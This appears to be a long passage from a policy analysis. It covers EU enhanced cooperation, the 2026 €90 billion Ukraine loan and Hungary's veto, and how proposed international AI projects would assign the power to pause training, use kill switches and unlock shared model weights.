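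The ambassadors made their last-resort finding only 16 days after the Commission presented its proposals. In the patent case, Spain had complained that less than six months of talks on languages was too short. But the Council of the EU's *Council Decision authorising enhanced cooperation on the establishment of a Loan* (2026) cites Ukraine's urgent need for money, and the states staying out had no reason to contest a finding that spared them the cost.

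Hungary's government expressed reservations at almost every stage. It alone abstained on 12 January, when the Council voted to send the draft authorisation to the Parliament, and according to a Council of the EU note of 27 January, it was expected to abstain again on the final text. A single abstention could not affect the outcome. Hungary had no vote on the loan regulation, the other governments outvoted it on the Ukraine Facility, and it could veto only the budget amendment.

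### Why the budget amendment needed all 27

The Union's long-term budget, formally called the multiannual financial framework, caps its spending from 2021 to 2027. A separate, higher limit caps how much the Union may collect from its members. The gap between the two limits is called the headroom. The Union does not normally spend this money, but it can use it as security when it borrows. If Ukraine did not repay, the Union could draw on the headroom to pay its own lenders.

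To honour the guarantee, the Union would have to spend above the cap. The *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2093* (2026) therefore lets it exceed the cap by up to €90 billion for that purpose. It also creates a reserve for the interest, but the Union may draw on the reserve only after looking for money elsewhere in the budget.

The 24 states could create a loan among themselves but not a separate cap, because the Union has one budget and the framework binds every member. Article 312 TFEU requires the Council to adopt the framework unanimously, with the Parliament's consent. Governments had already amended the framework in 2024 for a loan to Ukraine.

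The leaders already knew in December that this step needed unanimity. At the press conference after the summit, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2025) said the loan would rest on "a unanimous agreement to amend the MFF", the multiannual financial framework. The ambassadors' finding the same day also described the solution as combining enhanced cooperation with a unanimous vote. The leaders evidently thought that a state that paid nothing would have no reason to withhold its vote.

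Article 312 also allows the leaders to decide, unanimously, that the Council may adopt the framework by qualified majority. If they had done so in December, while all 27 agreed on the loan, Hungary could probably not have blocked the amendment later. But such a decision could have weakened every government's veto over the long-term budget, and few would have accepted that to protect one loan.

### Hungary's reversal

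On 27 January, two days before the Council authorised the cooperation, Russian oil stopped flowing to Hungary and Slovakia through the Druzhba pipeline, which crosses Ukraine. A Russian drone had damaged the pipeline, according to *Investigate oil pipeline damage to unblock Ukraine funds, Orbán tells EU* (Gavin, 2026). The Hungarian government accused Ukraine of keeping it closed on purpose.

The Parliament consented to the budget amendment on 11 February, by 490 votes to 130, so only the Council's vote remained. On 20 February Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, said his country would block the loan until the oil flowed again (The Kyiv Independent, *Hungary blocks EU's 90 billion euro loan to Ukraine, demanding Russian oil*, 2026). Ukraine offered to send oil through another pipeline, from Odesa to Brody, but Hungary kept its veto.

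Other leaders argued that Hungary had no right to change its mind. On 23 February, António Costa, the president of the European Council, wrote to Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, that "when leaders reach a consensus, they are bound by their decision" (Euronews, 2026). Costa said that any breach of this commitment would violate sincere cooperation, the treaty duty of member states and EU institutions to assist one another. The Commission's chief spokesperson, Paula Pinho, said the European Council's only condition for the loan was that three states would not take part financially, and that this condition had been met (European Pravda, *European Commission expects Orbán to honour pledge on €90bn Ukraine loan*, 2026).

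The political case against Orbán was strong, but the legal case was less clear. Under Article 15 of the Treaty on European Union, the European Council does not legislate. Its conclusions committed Orbán politically, but the budget amendment still needed a unanimous vote in the Council under Article 312 TFEU, so any government could block it. The other states could have cited Article 327 TFEU, which forbids non-participating states to impede an enhanced cooperation, but it is doubtful that this general duty can oblige a government to vote for a law. A lawsuit would also have been slow. The Court took more than two years to decide Spain's challenge to the patent regulations, and Ukraine needed the money within months.

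Within a week, Orbán suggested in a letter to Costa dated 26 February that he could drop the veto if the EU assessed the damage to the pipeline. But the dispute was still unresolved when the leaders met on 19 March. Several of them condemned his conduct at the meeting, and Costa promised that the Union would carry out the loan "one way or another", according to NV's *EU leaders explicitly condemn Viktor Orbán for blocking vital €90B loan* (2026). Twenty-five leaders backed a text in which the first payment was expected by the beginning of April, but the Union missed that date.

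The pipeline reopened on 22 April. The ambassadors approved the budget amendment the same day without debate. Governments had until the following afternoon to object in writing, and none did.

Hungary got what it had publicly demanded, though it is hard to tell whether the veto sped up the repairs. An anonymous EU official, quoted in European Pravda's *EU concerned that pressuring Orbán during elections in Hungary may backfire* (2026), suggested another motive, saying Orbán was being obstructive "with the elections in mind". Orbán lost power that spring, so the electoral reason for the veto disappeared at about the same time as the oil dispute.

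### Which act Hungary blocked

Press accounts of the veto contradict one another. Szijjártó spoke of blocking the loan, and many reports repeated the phrase. A week before the planned vote, European Pravda's *Council of European Union to formally adopt €90bn Ukraine loan package* (2026) reported that the package needed only a qualified majority. Euromaidan Press' *As Hungary blocks Ukraine’s €90 billion, the EU quietly splits* said that Hungary had vetoed the enhanced cooperation and that the other 26 states could go ahead without it.

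The Council's records rule this out. The Council had authorised the enhanced cooperation three weeks before Szijjártó's announcement, and the Council of the EU's *Draft minutes* (2026) show that it adopted the loan regulation on 24 February, four days after the announcement. The budget amendment is not on the list of laws adopted that day. The Council's notice of 23 April records the amendment's adoption, with the statement that "the required unanimity has been reached". Vysotska and Protz (2026), in *Council of the EU approves two acts for €90bn Ukraine loan*, reported this correctly in February.

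For two months, the Union had a valid law creating a loan that it could not pay out. Adopting the loan regulation early let the Commission begin the technical preparations. But Hungary's position was stronger than it would have been in December, because the other states had already promised Ukraine the money, passed the law and announced a date for the first payment.

### Ways round the veto

The 24 states could have avoided the unanimous vote by guaranteeing the loan themselves. Under the Commission's proposals of 3 December, individual states would have voluntarily guaranteed the reparations loan if governments did not amend the budget framework. But according to the authorising decision, some governments had made their support for the reparations loan conditional on a guarantee from the EU budget. National guarantees would also have put the risk directly on each state's finances, and governments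 might have needed parliamentary approval.

Governments had also discussed setting up a company outside the EU treaties, similar to the euro countries' rescue fund. Willing states would have moved the frozen Russian assets into it and reinvested them. This plan would not have needed a unanimous vote in the Council, but it would still have faced objections to using the assets. Bissinger and colleagues report that the European Central Bank had refused to guarantee the reparations loan, and that its president, Christine Lagarde, had warned that a legally contentious move could discourage investors from holding assets in euros.

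These options still existed in theory when Costa said that the Union would carry out the loan "one way or another". The text that 25 leaders supported in December had asked for technical and legal work on the reparations loan to continue. But governments had turned to EU borrowing because they could not agree on the alternatives, and a new scheme would have taken time to negotiate. Waiting for Hungary was probably the quickest and easiest course.

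Hungary's veto therefore came from the participants' choice to use the EU budget for the loan. Enhanced cooperation took away the outsiders' votes on the loan but not their votes on the budget, which all member states still shared. An outsider could gain similar leverage over any group that relies on something it owns jointly with non-participants, including the computers or model weights of a joint AI lab. Exempting Hungary from the loan's costs did not reduce this leverage and may have increased it, because Hungary could use its vote to bargain over oil with none of its own money at stake in the loan.

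### Was the reversal unprecedented?

Thu Nguyen, acting co-director of the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin research institute, told Euronews that this was "I think, the first time" a member state had vetoed a decision after agreeing not to. Euromaidan Press quotes the remark and goes further, calling the veto an escalation unprecedented in EU history.

The claim holds for the earlier enhanced cooperation cases. Sweden, Spain and Italy objected from the start, and when Greece and Estonia left their groups, the others were able to continue. None of these governments agreed to a project, stayed outside it and then blocked a law the project needed.

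The claim is too strong for the EU as a whole. In July 2020 all 27 leaders agreed on the long-term budget for 2021 to 2027 and a pandemic recovery fund. Hungary and Poland then held up both from November until December, when they relented. The legislation they blocked included the budget framework that Hungary refused to amend in 2026.

In 2020 Hungary and Poland's complaint was about the terms of the deal. They said a new law tying EU money to the rule of law went beyond what the leaders had agreed in July. In 2026 the terms had not changed, and Hungary's demand concerned an oil pipeline. Nguyen's claim may well be right if it means that no government had openly broken an agreement over an unrelated matter before, but establishing that would take a systematic search of past vetoes.

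### How the three states avoid the cost

Participating states normally bear the costs of an enhanced cooperation, but the interest on this loan comes from the EU budget, to which all 27 member states contribute. The authorising decision therefore entitles Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia to an adjustment of their budget contributions, covering both the loan's running costs and any payment under the guarantee.

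Agence Europe put the expected interest at €1 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year after that, or around €20 billion in total. Contributions are divided by national income, and the three states' combined share is 3.74%. On these figures, the other 24 would take on about €37 million in extra interest in 2027, €112 million in each later year and €750 million in total. If Ukraine repaid nothing and the Union had to cover the full €90 billion, the three states' share would have been about €3.4 billion.

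These sums are small for the 24, which helps explain why the exemption was easy to grant. But the exemption may not protect the three states from every effect. When the Council adopted the budget amendment, eight governments, including those of Germany, France and the Netherlands, issued a statement on the interest due in 2027. They welcomed the Commission's commitment to pay it first from money available under the existing spending cap, and then from existing reserves. Money used this way can't fund other EU spending that might have benefited Hungary or Slovakia, and adjusting their contributions would not restore that spending.

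A state that joins the loan later must pay its share of the interest from the date it joins and share the guarantee for the whole loan, including money Ukraine received before that date. Otherwise a government could wait until the risk became clearer and guarantee only the money not yet paid out.

### Since April 2026

The amendment allowed the Commission to begin payments as soon as possible in the second quarter of 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council finalises EUR 90 bn support loan to Ukraine* (2026).

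It is unclear whether anyone has challenged the arrangement in court. The usual two-month deadline for challenging these laws had passed for all of them by the summer. The three states outside the loan had little reason to sue, since they pay nothing towards it and all eventually voted for the budget amendment.

The loan also has no obvious successor that combines enhanced cooperation with a guarantee from the common budget. Bissinger and colleagues left open whether it would become a model for later EU decisions. The next group to use enhanced cooperation may well be the states that want common rules on parenthood. Their courts would apply those rules, and the EU budget would cover at most administrative costs, so Hungary would have no comparable vote to withhold.

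## What the blocking states lost, kept and gained

Hungary paid nothing towards the Ukraine loan and still held it up for two months. In the earlier cases, no state that stayed out had that much power once the others had gone ahead. Most of these states kept the new rules out of their own territory, but they gave up their vote on the content and could not protect their citizens and companies from the rules' effects abroad.

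### The five cases compared

The table counts years from the Commission's first proposal. For the loan, it counts the years to operation up to the day the Council adopted the budget amendment, which removed the last obstacle to payment.

| Case | Who blocked, and why | Years to authorisation | Years to operation | Effects on outsiders | Joined later | What still needed all member states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
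| Divorce law | Sweden, over foreign law in its courts | 4.0 | 5.9 | Their citizens may divorce abroad under the common rules | Lithuania, Greece, Estonia | Nothing |
| Unitary patent | Spain and Italy, over languages | 10.7 | 22.9 | Their companies can own the patents, and can infringe them abroad | Italy | Nothing, but the patent court needed a separate treaty |
| European Public Prosecutor's Office | Several states, including Sweden and Hungary, which cited sovereignty | 3.7 | 7.9 | Requests for evidence, and better protection of the shared budget | Nine states, including Sweden and Hungary | Extending the Office to other crimes |
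| Financial transaction tax | Several states that opposed any common tax | 1.3 | Never | Their banks would have owed tax | None, and Estonia left | Nothing, but every participant had a veto |
| Ukraine loan | Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia, over the cost | 0.2 | 0.4 | Exemption from the cost | None | The budget amendment |

Quick authorisation did not guarantee success. The tax was authorised sooner than the divorce rules, the patent or the Office, but it is the only one of the five projects that never took effect. Outsiders caused little of the delay after authorisation, except with the loan. The patent was delayed mainly by the wait for participants to ratify the court treaty, and the tax failed because the participants disagreed among themselves.

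The loan took less than twelve weeks, while Gerards and Wessels found in 2019 that the projects completed by then had taken four to twelve years from the first proposal to the implementing act.

How much control an outsider kept depended on where the rules applied. Sweden kept foreign divorce law out of its courts. Spain kept unitary patents out of its home market, but its companies still faced them in their export markets. If the participants had adopted the Commission's version of the financial transaction tax, the British government could not have kept it away from London banks at all.

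Some states that stayed out also gained. Spanish companies can obtain unitary patents, Hungary avoided the cost of the loan, and states outside the Public Prosecutor's Office benefit from its work against fraud.

### What a refusal is worth

A government considering a veto has to compare three outcomes: the status quo, worth 0 to it; the common deal, worth D; and being outside while the others proceed, worth E. Without enhanced cooperation, a veto preserves the status quo, so the government accepts the deal only if D is at least 0. With enhanced cooperation, a veto leaves the government outside while the others proceed, so it accepts the deal if D is at least E.

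The effect on the government's bargaining position depends on whether E is negative or positive, as two invented examples show.

| Example | Common deal (D) | Outside while others proceed (E) | Without enhanced cooperation | With enhanced cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost customers | −€30 million a year | −€40 million a year | Blocks | Accepts |
| Fraud prevention | +€10 million a year | +€20 million a year | Accepts | Stays out |

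In the first example, companies inside the group win customers from companies outside it. This costs the outside state €40 million a year, while adapting to the common rules would cost it €30 million. Its government therefore accepts the deal, although the state ends up €30 million a year worse off than if nobody had acted.

In the second example, the others pay for a joint campaign against customs fraud, and the outsider gains €20 million from it without contributing. If it joined and paid its share, it would gain only €10 million. It would have accepted the deal if the alternative had been no campaign, but enhanced cooperation lets the others go ahead without it, so it prefers to stay out. The others then have to improve their offer or carry on without that state.

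Both examples assume that the others will certainly go ahead. If the government doubts this, refusing is worth E multiplied by the probability that they will. In the first example, the government gives way only if it puts that probability at 75% or more, since 75% of €40 million is €30 million. In January 2008, the EU's justice commissioner ruled out going ahead without Sweden, so Sweden had little reason to expect the others to proceed.

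A negative E may also be too small to change a government's mind. The United Kingdom expected the financial transaction tax to harm it even if it stayed out, but evidently thought joining would be worse.

In *Club-in-the-club*, Berglöf, Burkart and colleagues (2012) analyse cases where staying out leaves a member worse off. In their economic model, an organisation's members contribute effort to a common good, and the smallest contribution determines how much everyone receives. Under unanimity, the member with the highest cost of effort therefore sets the level for all. The model leaves out side payments, so the others cannot pay that member to do more.

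Suppose there are ten members. The weakest member's benefit is ten times the common level of effort, and its cost is that level squared. It does best at a level of 5, where its net gain is 50 − 25 = 25. If the other nine form an inner club, the outsider's gain falls by 1 for each club member, so a weakest member that refuses to do more is left with 25 − 9 = 16. A common level of 8 would also give it 80 − 64 = 16, so it will agree to any level up to 8. At 8, both D and E are 9 below the status quo.

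In this model, the threat works only if the others can form the inner club without unanimous approval and the club harms those left outside. Enhanced cooperation normally meets the first condition, though not in foreign policy. Whether it meets the second depends on the project. Berglöf and colleagues also find that inner clubs never form under simple majority voting, because the majority can already raise the common level. This is consistent with the EU record, in which every case up to 2022 arose where the treaties required unanimity.

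Their model assumes that an inner club chooses its own members, whereas the EU treaties keep enhanced cooperation open to every member state. A government that can join later risks less by refusing at first, but it has to accept the rules already in place. *Whatever is left of the #EUCouncil*, Sanchez-Graells's comment on the 2013 patent judgment, compared this to the effort of jumping onto a moving train. It argued that vetoes had lost much of their force, that second-best compromises had become more attractive, and that Spain and Italy would lose too much by staying outside the patent. Italy joined two years later, but Spain has managed without it.

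### Which benefits draw outsiders in

The value of E depends largely on what the group produces. Kölliker (2001) argues in *Bringing Together Or Driving Apart the Union* that the type of good determines whether states that first refused will eventually join. It matters whether the group can withhold the benefit from outsiders and how each additional user affects the rest.

Kölliker distinguishes six types of goods and expects outside states to be drawn in most strongly by networks that can exclude them. The Schengen area of passport-free travel is an example, because a country outside it keeps its border checks and each new member makes the area more useful to the others. He expects the weakest draw from common pool resources, which are open to everyone and shrink with use. For example, if a group of states taxes mobile capital, a state outside the group can attract that capital with a lower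 rate, an advantage it would lose by joining.

The theory fitted the four policies Kölliker examined well. Schengen, the single currency and the Dublin Convention, which determines which country handles an asylum claim, all drew in reluctant states, while tax harmonisation made little progress. He published the theory nine years before any group used enhanced cooperation, so the later cases are a fair test of it. Kroll and Leuffen (2015) compared nine cases and likewise found that the use of the procedure depends largely on how a policy affects the states outside it.

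The financial transaction tax fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. The tax concerned a mobile tax base, no further state joined and one left. But it never took effect, so governments never experienced the difference between being inside and outside. The Commission had also designed it to reach banks outside the participating states, which would have removed much of the advantage of staying out.

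The Ukraine loan fits as well. If Ukraine's defence makes Europe safer, Hungary benefits whether or not it shares the cost. Its government may not have seen the loan as a benefit, but either way it had no financial reason to join.

The divorce rules put little pressure on outsiders to join or to stay out. Gerards and Wessels describe the family-law projects as having neutral effects on outsiders, or none. Three states joined the divorce rules late, and Sweden has stayed out for sixteen years with little harm to itself.

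According to Kölliker's theory, the unitary patent should have drawn Spain in, because it becomes more useful with each country it covers. But companies from non-participating states can own one too, so Spanish companies get much of the benefit without Spain taking part. The participating states could hardly have refused them, because enhanced cooperation must not discriminate in trade between member states. The treaty rules that protect non-participating states therefore also reduce their incentive to join.

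The Public Prosecutor's Office is the hardest case for the theory. Its work protects a budget that all member states share, so outsiders should have preferred to free-ride. Yet nine states joined the original sixteen, more than in any other case. One explanation, from Friends of Europe, is that VAT fraudsters may move to countries where the Office has no powers. Staying out would then expose a country to more fraud, even though it would still share in the main benefit.

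That may have influenced some governments, but Poland and Hungary joined after voters replaced governments that opposed the Office. Hungary was also seeking the release of EU funds at the time. Kölliker's theory explains what a country stands to gain or lose, and a new government can judge the same gains and losses differently.

A minimum number of participants can reduce free-riding, because a state cannot stay out and still benefit if the project would fail without it. *Flexible Integration* (Harstad, 2006) gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which could take effect only if countries responsible for enough emissions ratified it. At one point, this meant that the outcome depended on Russia. The EU's minimum of nine states is usually too low to have the same effect. It mattered briefly in March 2010, when Greece left the divorce project and any of the nine remaining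 states could have ended it by withdrawing.

### Does the threat of going ahead work?

Friends of Europe argues that the "shadow of enhanced cooperation" has sometimes been enough to get reluctant states to agree. Its examples, which Böttner also cites, are the European arrest warrant of 2002 and the energy tax directive of 2003. In each case, supporters raised the possibility of going ahead without the objectors, and unanimous agreement followed.

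The sequence of events supports the claim, but there are other explanations. The Commission proposed the arrest warrant on 19 September 2001, eight days after the attacks on New York and Washington. Governments wanted to show that they could act together against terrorism, which added to the pressure on Italy.

The threat was also weaker than it would be now, because under the law at the time Italy could have tried to veto the authorisation as well as the original proposal. The other governments could have responded with a separate international treaty, which Italy could not veto, and that possibility may have worried it more.

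The idea of using enhanced cooperation for energy taxation brought no immediate agreement. Governments still disagreed at the end of 2001, but their leaders took up the matter in March 2002, and the Council adopted the directive in October 2003. By then the Treaty of Nice had made the threat of enhanced cooperation more credible. But the directive also let many countries keep exemptions, and these concessions may have done more than the threat to win them over.

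Böttner also describes proposals on which the idea of enhanced cooperation had no such effect. In 2005 the Commission proposed common rules on car taxes as part of a plan to cut carbon dioxide emissions. The member of the European Parliament responsible for the legislation suggested enhanced cooperation, but governments abandoned the proposal. Böttner thinks the keener states did not want to carry a burden that others escaped. As in the fraud example above, outsiders would have benefited from lower emissions without sharing that burden.

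The Commission's 2012 proposal for a European legal form for charitable foundations ended similarly. Some members of the European Parliament called for enhanced cooperation, but governments doubted whether a smaller group could use the treaty article the proposal relied on. Because enhanced cooperation might not have been lawful, the threat of it put little pressure on the opponents. Governments also rejected enhanced cooperation for the anti-discrimination directive.

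The cases that went ahead without some states also count against the claim, because Sweden, Spain and Italy all held out until the others carried out the threat. The threat may still have had some effect on less determined governments, including some that took part in the Public Prosecutor's Office from the start despite objections from their parliaments.

The pandemic recovery fund may be a better example than either the arrest warrant or the energy tax. In late 2020, while Hungary and Poland were blocking the fund, politicians and academics publicly suggested using enhanced cooperation to set it up without them. Exclusion would clearly have left both countries worse off, because they would have lost large sums, and they relented within weeks. But the other leaders also gave them assurances about how the Union would apply its new rule-of-law regulation, and it is hard to say whether these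 assurances or the prospect of exclusion mattered more.

It is therefore unclear how often the threat works. Governments rarely admit to giving way under pressure, so some successes may have gone unnoticed, but observers can also easily credit the threat with any compromise that followed it. A 2017 survey cited by Böttner suggests that many governments do not see flexible cooperation mainly as a way to break a blockade. Only 23% of the officials surveyed named this as their country's main motive, while 36% named demonstrating the benefits of collective European action.

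A clearer test may come soon. In February 2026, according to Friends of Europe, the presidents of the Commission and the European Council named two projects that could go ahead by enhanced cooperation if the whole Union failed to agree on them by the end of the year: a first set of measures to integrate capital markets, and EU Inc., an optional European legal form for companies. EU Inc. could make the participating states more attractive to founders and investors at the expense of the rest, so the threat of being left out, if it works at all, should work better there than it did on divorce law.

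Using the threat can also do harm. Emmanouilidis (2009) accepted that the threat might occasionally have had short-term effects, but argued that overall it had damaged the idea of flexible cooperation. Governments came to associate that idea with a closed core of countries that would decide the Union's future, rather than with a practical way to solve problems together.

### Fragmentation and dissent

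Critics of enhanced cooperation fear that it will divide the Union into overlapping groups with different rules. Family law shows how this can happen. Twelve states apply both the divorce rules and the rules on couples' property, eleven apply only one of the two, and four apply neither. A Latvian court uses the common rules to decide which law governs a divorce, but Latvia's own rules to decide which law governs the couple's property.

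Böttner regrets that the governments did not link the two projects. He thinks they could lawfully have required states to take part in the divorce rules if they wanted to join the property rules. That would have been tidier, but it would have excluded Sweden, Finland, the Netherlands and three other states unless they accepted divorce rules they had not wanted.

Friends of Europe replies that one shared rule for 20 states plus seven national rules is less fragmented than 27 national rules. This is a good answer for any single project but less convincing for a whole field of law, where people have to find out which countries belong to which group.

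Harstad's model compares voluntary participation with a simple majority vote that binds everyone or no one. If outsiders gain nothing from the project, voluntary participation is better on average only if states differ enough in how much they value the project. The gap between its value to the keenest state and its value to the least keen must be more than four times what each participant gains from everyone else taking part. But in most of the EU cases the alternative was unanimity, which makes a common project much less likely to pass, so voluntary participation looks better than it does in Harstad's comparison.

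Fragmentation would be more serious if the same countries were always left out. In 2019 Gerards and Wessels found that France and Germany had taken part in every case, while northern, central and eastern European states were less likely to participate than western and southern ones. That division has since weakened. Poland, Sweden and Hungary have joined the Public Prosecutor's Office, and most northern and eastern states take part in the Ukraine loan.

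Another objection is that enhanced cooperation punishes governments for disagreeing. IPRinfo's *Abusing Enhanced Cooperation* describes the unitary patent as "imposed differentiation" and warns that such abuse could promote disintegration. Fabbrini (2012) argued that the procedure exists only to let some states integrate sooner than others. The Court of Justice did not accept that limit in the patent case, but the political concern remains. Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux* (2026), which covers a German plan to reduce vetoes in foreign policy, reports that smaller countries in particular see unanimity as a potential lifeline.

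Bordignon and Brusco (2006) argue in *On enhanced cooperation* that a smaller group also disadvantages the states left outside by changing the status quo, since a country that later wants to cooperate has to start from the group's rules. The treaties guarantee such a country the right to join, but they don't guarantee that it can renegotiate those rules. In Bordignon and Brusco's model, forming a smaller group can be the best course if its members can commit themselves to taking the outsiders' interests into account. Without that commitment, the outsiders may suffer.

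But a veto also harms others. If Sweden's refusal had blocked the divorce rules, couples in Germany and Italy would have gone without them, even though the rules need not apply in Sweden. Schimmelfennig, a political scientist, argues that letting states integrate to different degrees has greatly helped the Union to deepen and enlarge. In his view, this is easiest when a large group agrees and the effects on outsiders are small. The complaint about punishing dissent is therefore weak for the divorce rules and much stronger for the financial transaction tax, which would have charged banks in countries that had refused it.

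During the dispute over the rule of law in Poland, some legal scholars discussed using enhanced cooperation to effectively expel a member state by continuing the Union's work without it. Böttner considers this very difficult because the treaties have a separate procedure for breaches of the Union's values, and Poland could have asked to join each new project.

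## Who could stop training in proposals for a joint AI project

EU states that objected to a project had to work within treaty rules written long before. The founders of a joint AI lab could write their own rules on who may halt training, who may restart it and whether the other members may continue. Several published proposals include some of these rules, but none includes all of them.

States might build advanced AI together because few could afford to do it alone, and because a country that stays out may have little say over how others use it. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Building CERN for AI* that a European lab would need €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. The United States has more money, but it could still gain from sharing the cost, recruiting from allied countries and securing its supply of chips. Partners with a large combined lead over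 their rivals could also slow down or pause at dangerous moments without being overtaken. But a joint project would probably make decisions more slowly, and more governments would have to keep its secrets.

### Forethought's plan and the American majority

The most detailed plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The plan includes a draft treaty in plain English. It is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. In a footnote to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, the author says they have grown more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve the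 problem of making AI do what people intend.

The project would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, and large companies could buy in later. All members would agree not to train the most advanced models without the project's approval.

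Votes depend on equity, but only countries can vote.

| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing, including non-members | 10% | Unclear |
| For sale to other members, including companies | 23% | Countries only |

A simple majority is enough for most decisions, so the United States could make them alone, as Forethought intended. Under the plan in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), other countries would have meaningful influence over only a few decisions, and the United States would run the project from day to day. This should make the plan easier for the American government to accept and keep the project from getting stuck in bureaucracy.

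Major decisions require more than a simple majority. They include setting the aims and limits that developers train into the AI, deploying a model and releasing its weights. The draft treaty adds others, such as choosing the company that develops the AI and amending the treaty. Neither list includes starting, pausing or resuming a training run, so a simple majority would presumably decide those. The United States could then order or end a pause on its own, while the other members, with at most 48% of the votes between them, could not.

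Members in the minority would have more influence after training, because deploying a model is a major decision that a large enough minority could block. The project's "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety conditions for developing more capable models, might also give them some protection. This policy could specify when training must stop, and the draft treaty requires a two-thirds majority to adopt it. But the treaty does not prescribe the policy's contents, so members would still have to negotiate any rule on pausing.

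### Two versions of the rule for major decisions

In Forethought's summary, the plan requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, while the draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. This difference matters a lot to the smaller founders.

| | Rule in the summary | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Can the United States block a major decision alone? | Yes | Yes |
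| Can any four of the other founders block one together? | Yes | Not without more than a third of the votes |
| Can the United States pass one alone? | No | Yes, if at least 22% of the equity carries no votes |

Under the summary's rule, a major decision needs six of the nine founders, so any four can block it, however little equity they hold. Under the draft treaty's rule, the eight smaller founders could not block a decision without support from countries that joined later, because their combined 15% of the equity would normally give them far less than a third of the votes.

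The American share of the votes would also rise above 52% if companies bought equity, because company-held equity carries no votes. If *n*% of the equity carries no votes, the American share is 52/(100 − *n*). If companies held 10% of the equity, the American share would be 57.8%. If they held 22%, it would be exactly two thirds. Forethought's plan lets companies and other new members buy up to 23%.

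Companies might not need to buy that much. The draft treaty lists influence over the project's decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests the equity reserved for non-members carries no votes. If that equity makes up the full 10%, companies would need to hold only another 12% for the United States to reach two thirds of the votes. Unless unsold equity counted in the total, the United States could also start above two thirds, before anyone bought the 23%.

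Under the draft treaty's rule, the United States could then make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty, so the other founders could not rely on protections that existed only in the treaty's text. Under the summary's rule, the United States would still need the support of five other founders.

### Kill switches and locked weights

Forethought also proposes physical and technical safeguards that do not depend on how much equity a founder holds. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The main purpose is to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centres once the project has developed AGI.

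Forethought does not say whether one founder could use the switches alone or several would have to agree. If each founder could act alone, New Zealand could stop a training run that it could not stop by vote. The plan also does not specify whether a founder could shut down data centres in other countries, or who could switch them back on. The draft treaty has no provision for the switches.

In another footnote, Forethought concedes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". It offers a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the project's chips and can destroy them if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. If the eight smaller founders divided half of the chips equally, each could destroy 6.25% of the total. That could disrupt a training run, but all eight would have to act to remove half of the project's computing power.

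If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and distribute parts to the founders, so that decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders. Forethought suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret, such as a decryption key, into shares.

A simple version uses a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives one other point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the secret, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but two points determine the line and therefore the secret. To require six holders, the project would use a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine. Five founders who combined their shares would learn nothing about the key.

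With nine founders, six can unlock the weights, so four must refuse to keep them locked.

| Founders acting together | Can unlock the weights | Can keep them locked |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | No | No |
| The five Five Eyes countries | No | Yes |
| Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom, Canada and Australia | No | No |
| All founders except the United States | Yes | Yes |

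The four chip-supply countries could keep the weights locked against the wishes of the whole Five Eyes alliance, but only if all four acted together. The United States could decide most other matters alone, but it would have no more power over the lock than New Zealand.

The lock would be better at preventing the use of a finished model than at stopping a training run. Chips need the weights during training, so the founders would normally have unlocked the weights before the project continued training an existing model. Forethought does not specify whether the founders' consent would cover one run, a fixed period or all later use. They also could not use the lock to prevent the project from training a new model from scratch, since there would be no weights to unlock.

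### Intelsat's 60-day limit

Forethought modelled the plan on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat's founders dealt with deadlock. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but it needed another 12.5% from other members for fourteen kinds of important decision. The European members could block these decisions if they all voted together, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them.

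If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan then had exactly enough votes to let the United States go ahead. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch for two months, but they needed another ally's support to stop it permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

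Forethought's AGI plan has no such time limit. Under the rule in its summary, four founders could block the deployment of a model indefinitely.

### A treaty with vetoes in both directions

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose worldwide limits on AI training instead of a shared lab. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, somewhat less than developers used for some of the more capable models of mid-2025. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations require approval and monitoring.

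An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its only initial members are the United States and China. A technical body monitors training and can change the limits, but any Council member can veto its decisions. The Council itself decides by consensus. A single member can therefore block any proposal to tighten or loosen the limits.

| Decision | Who takes it | If one Council member objects |
|---|---|---|
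| Raise or lower a training limit | Technical body | The limit stays the same |
| Lower a limit in an emergency | The technical body's director | The change lapses after 30 days |
| Start a monitored run | American and Chinese inspectors on site | The run does not start |
| Pause a monitored run | Technical body | The run apparently continues |
| Resume a paused run | Technical body | The run apparently stays paused |
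| Amend the agreement | Council | The agreement stays the same |

The two entries marked "apparently" depend on how one reads the veto. The draft gives each member a veto over the technical body's decisions and makes no exception for orders to pause. Read literally, the draft would let the United States veto an order to pause an American training run. This may be an oversight, since the veto would make such orders least effective against the two countries with the most advanced AI.

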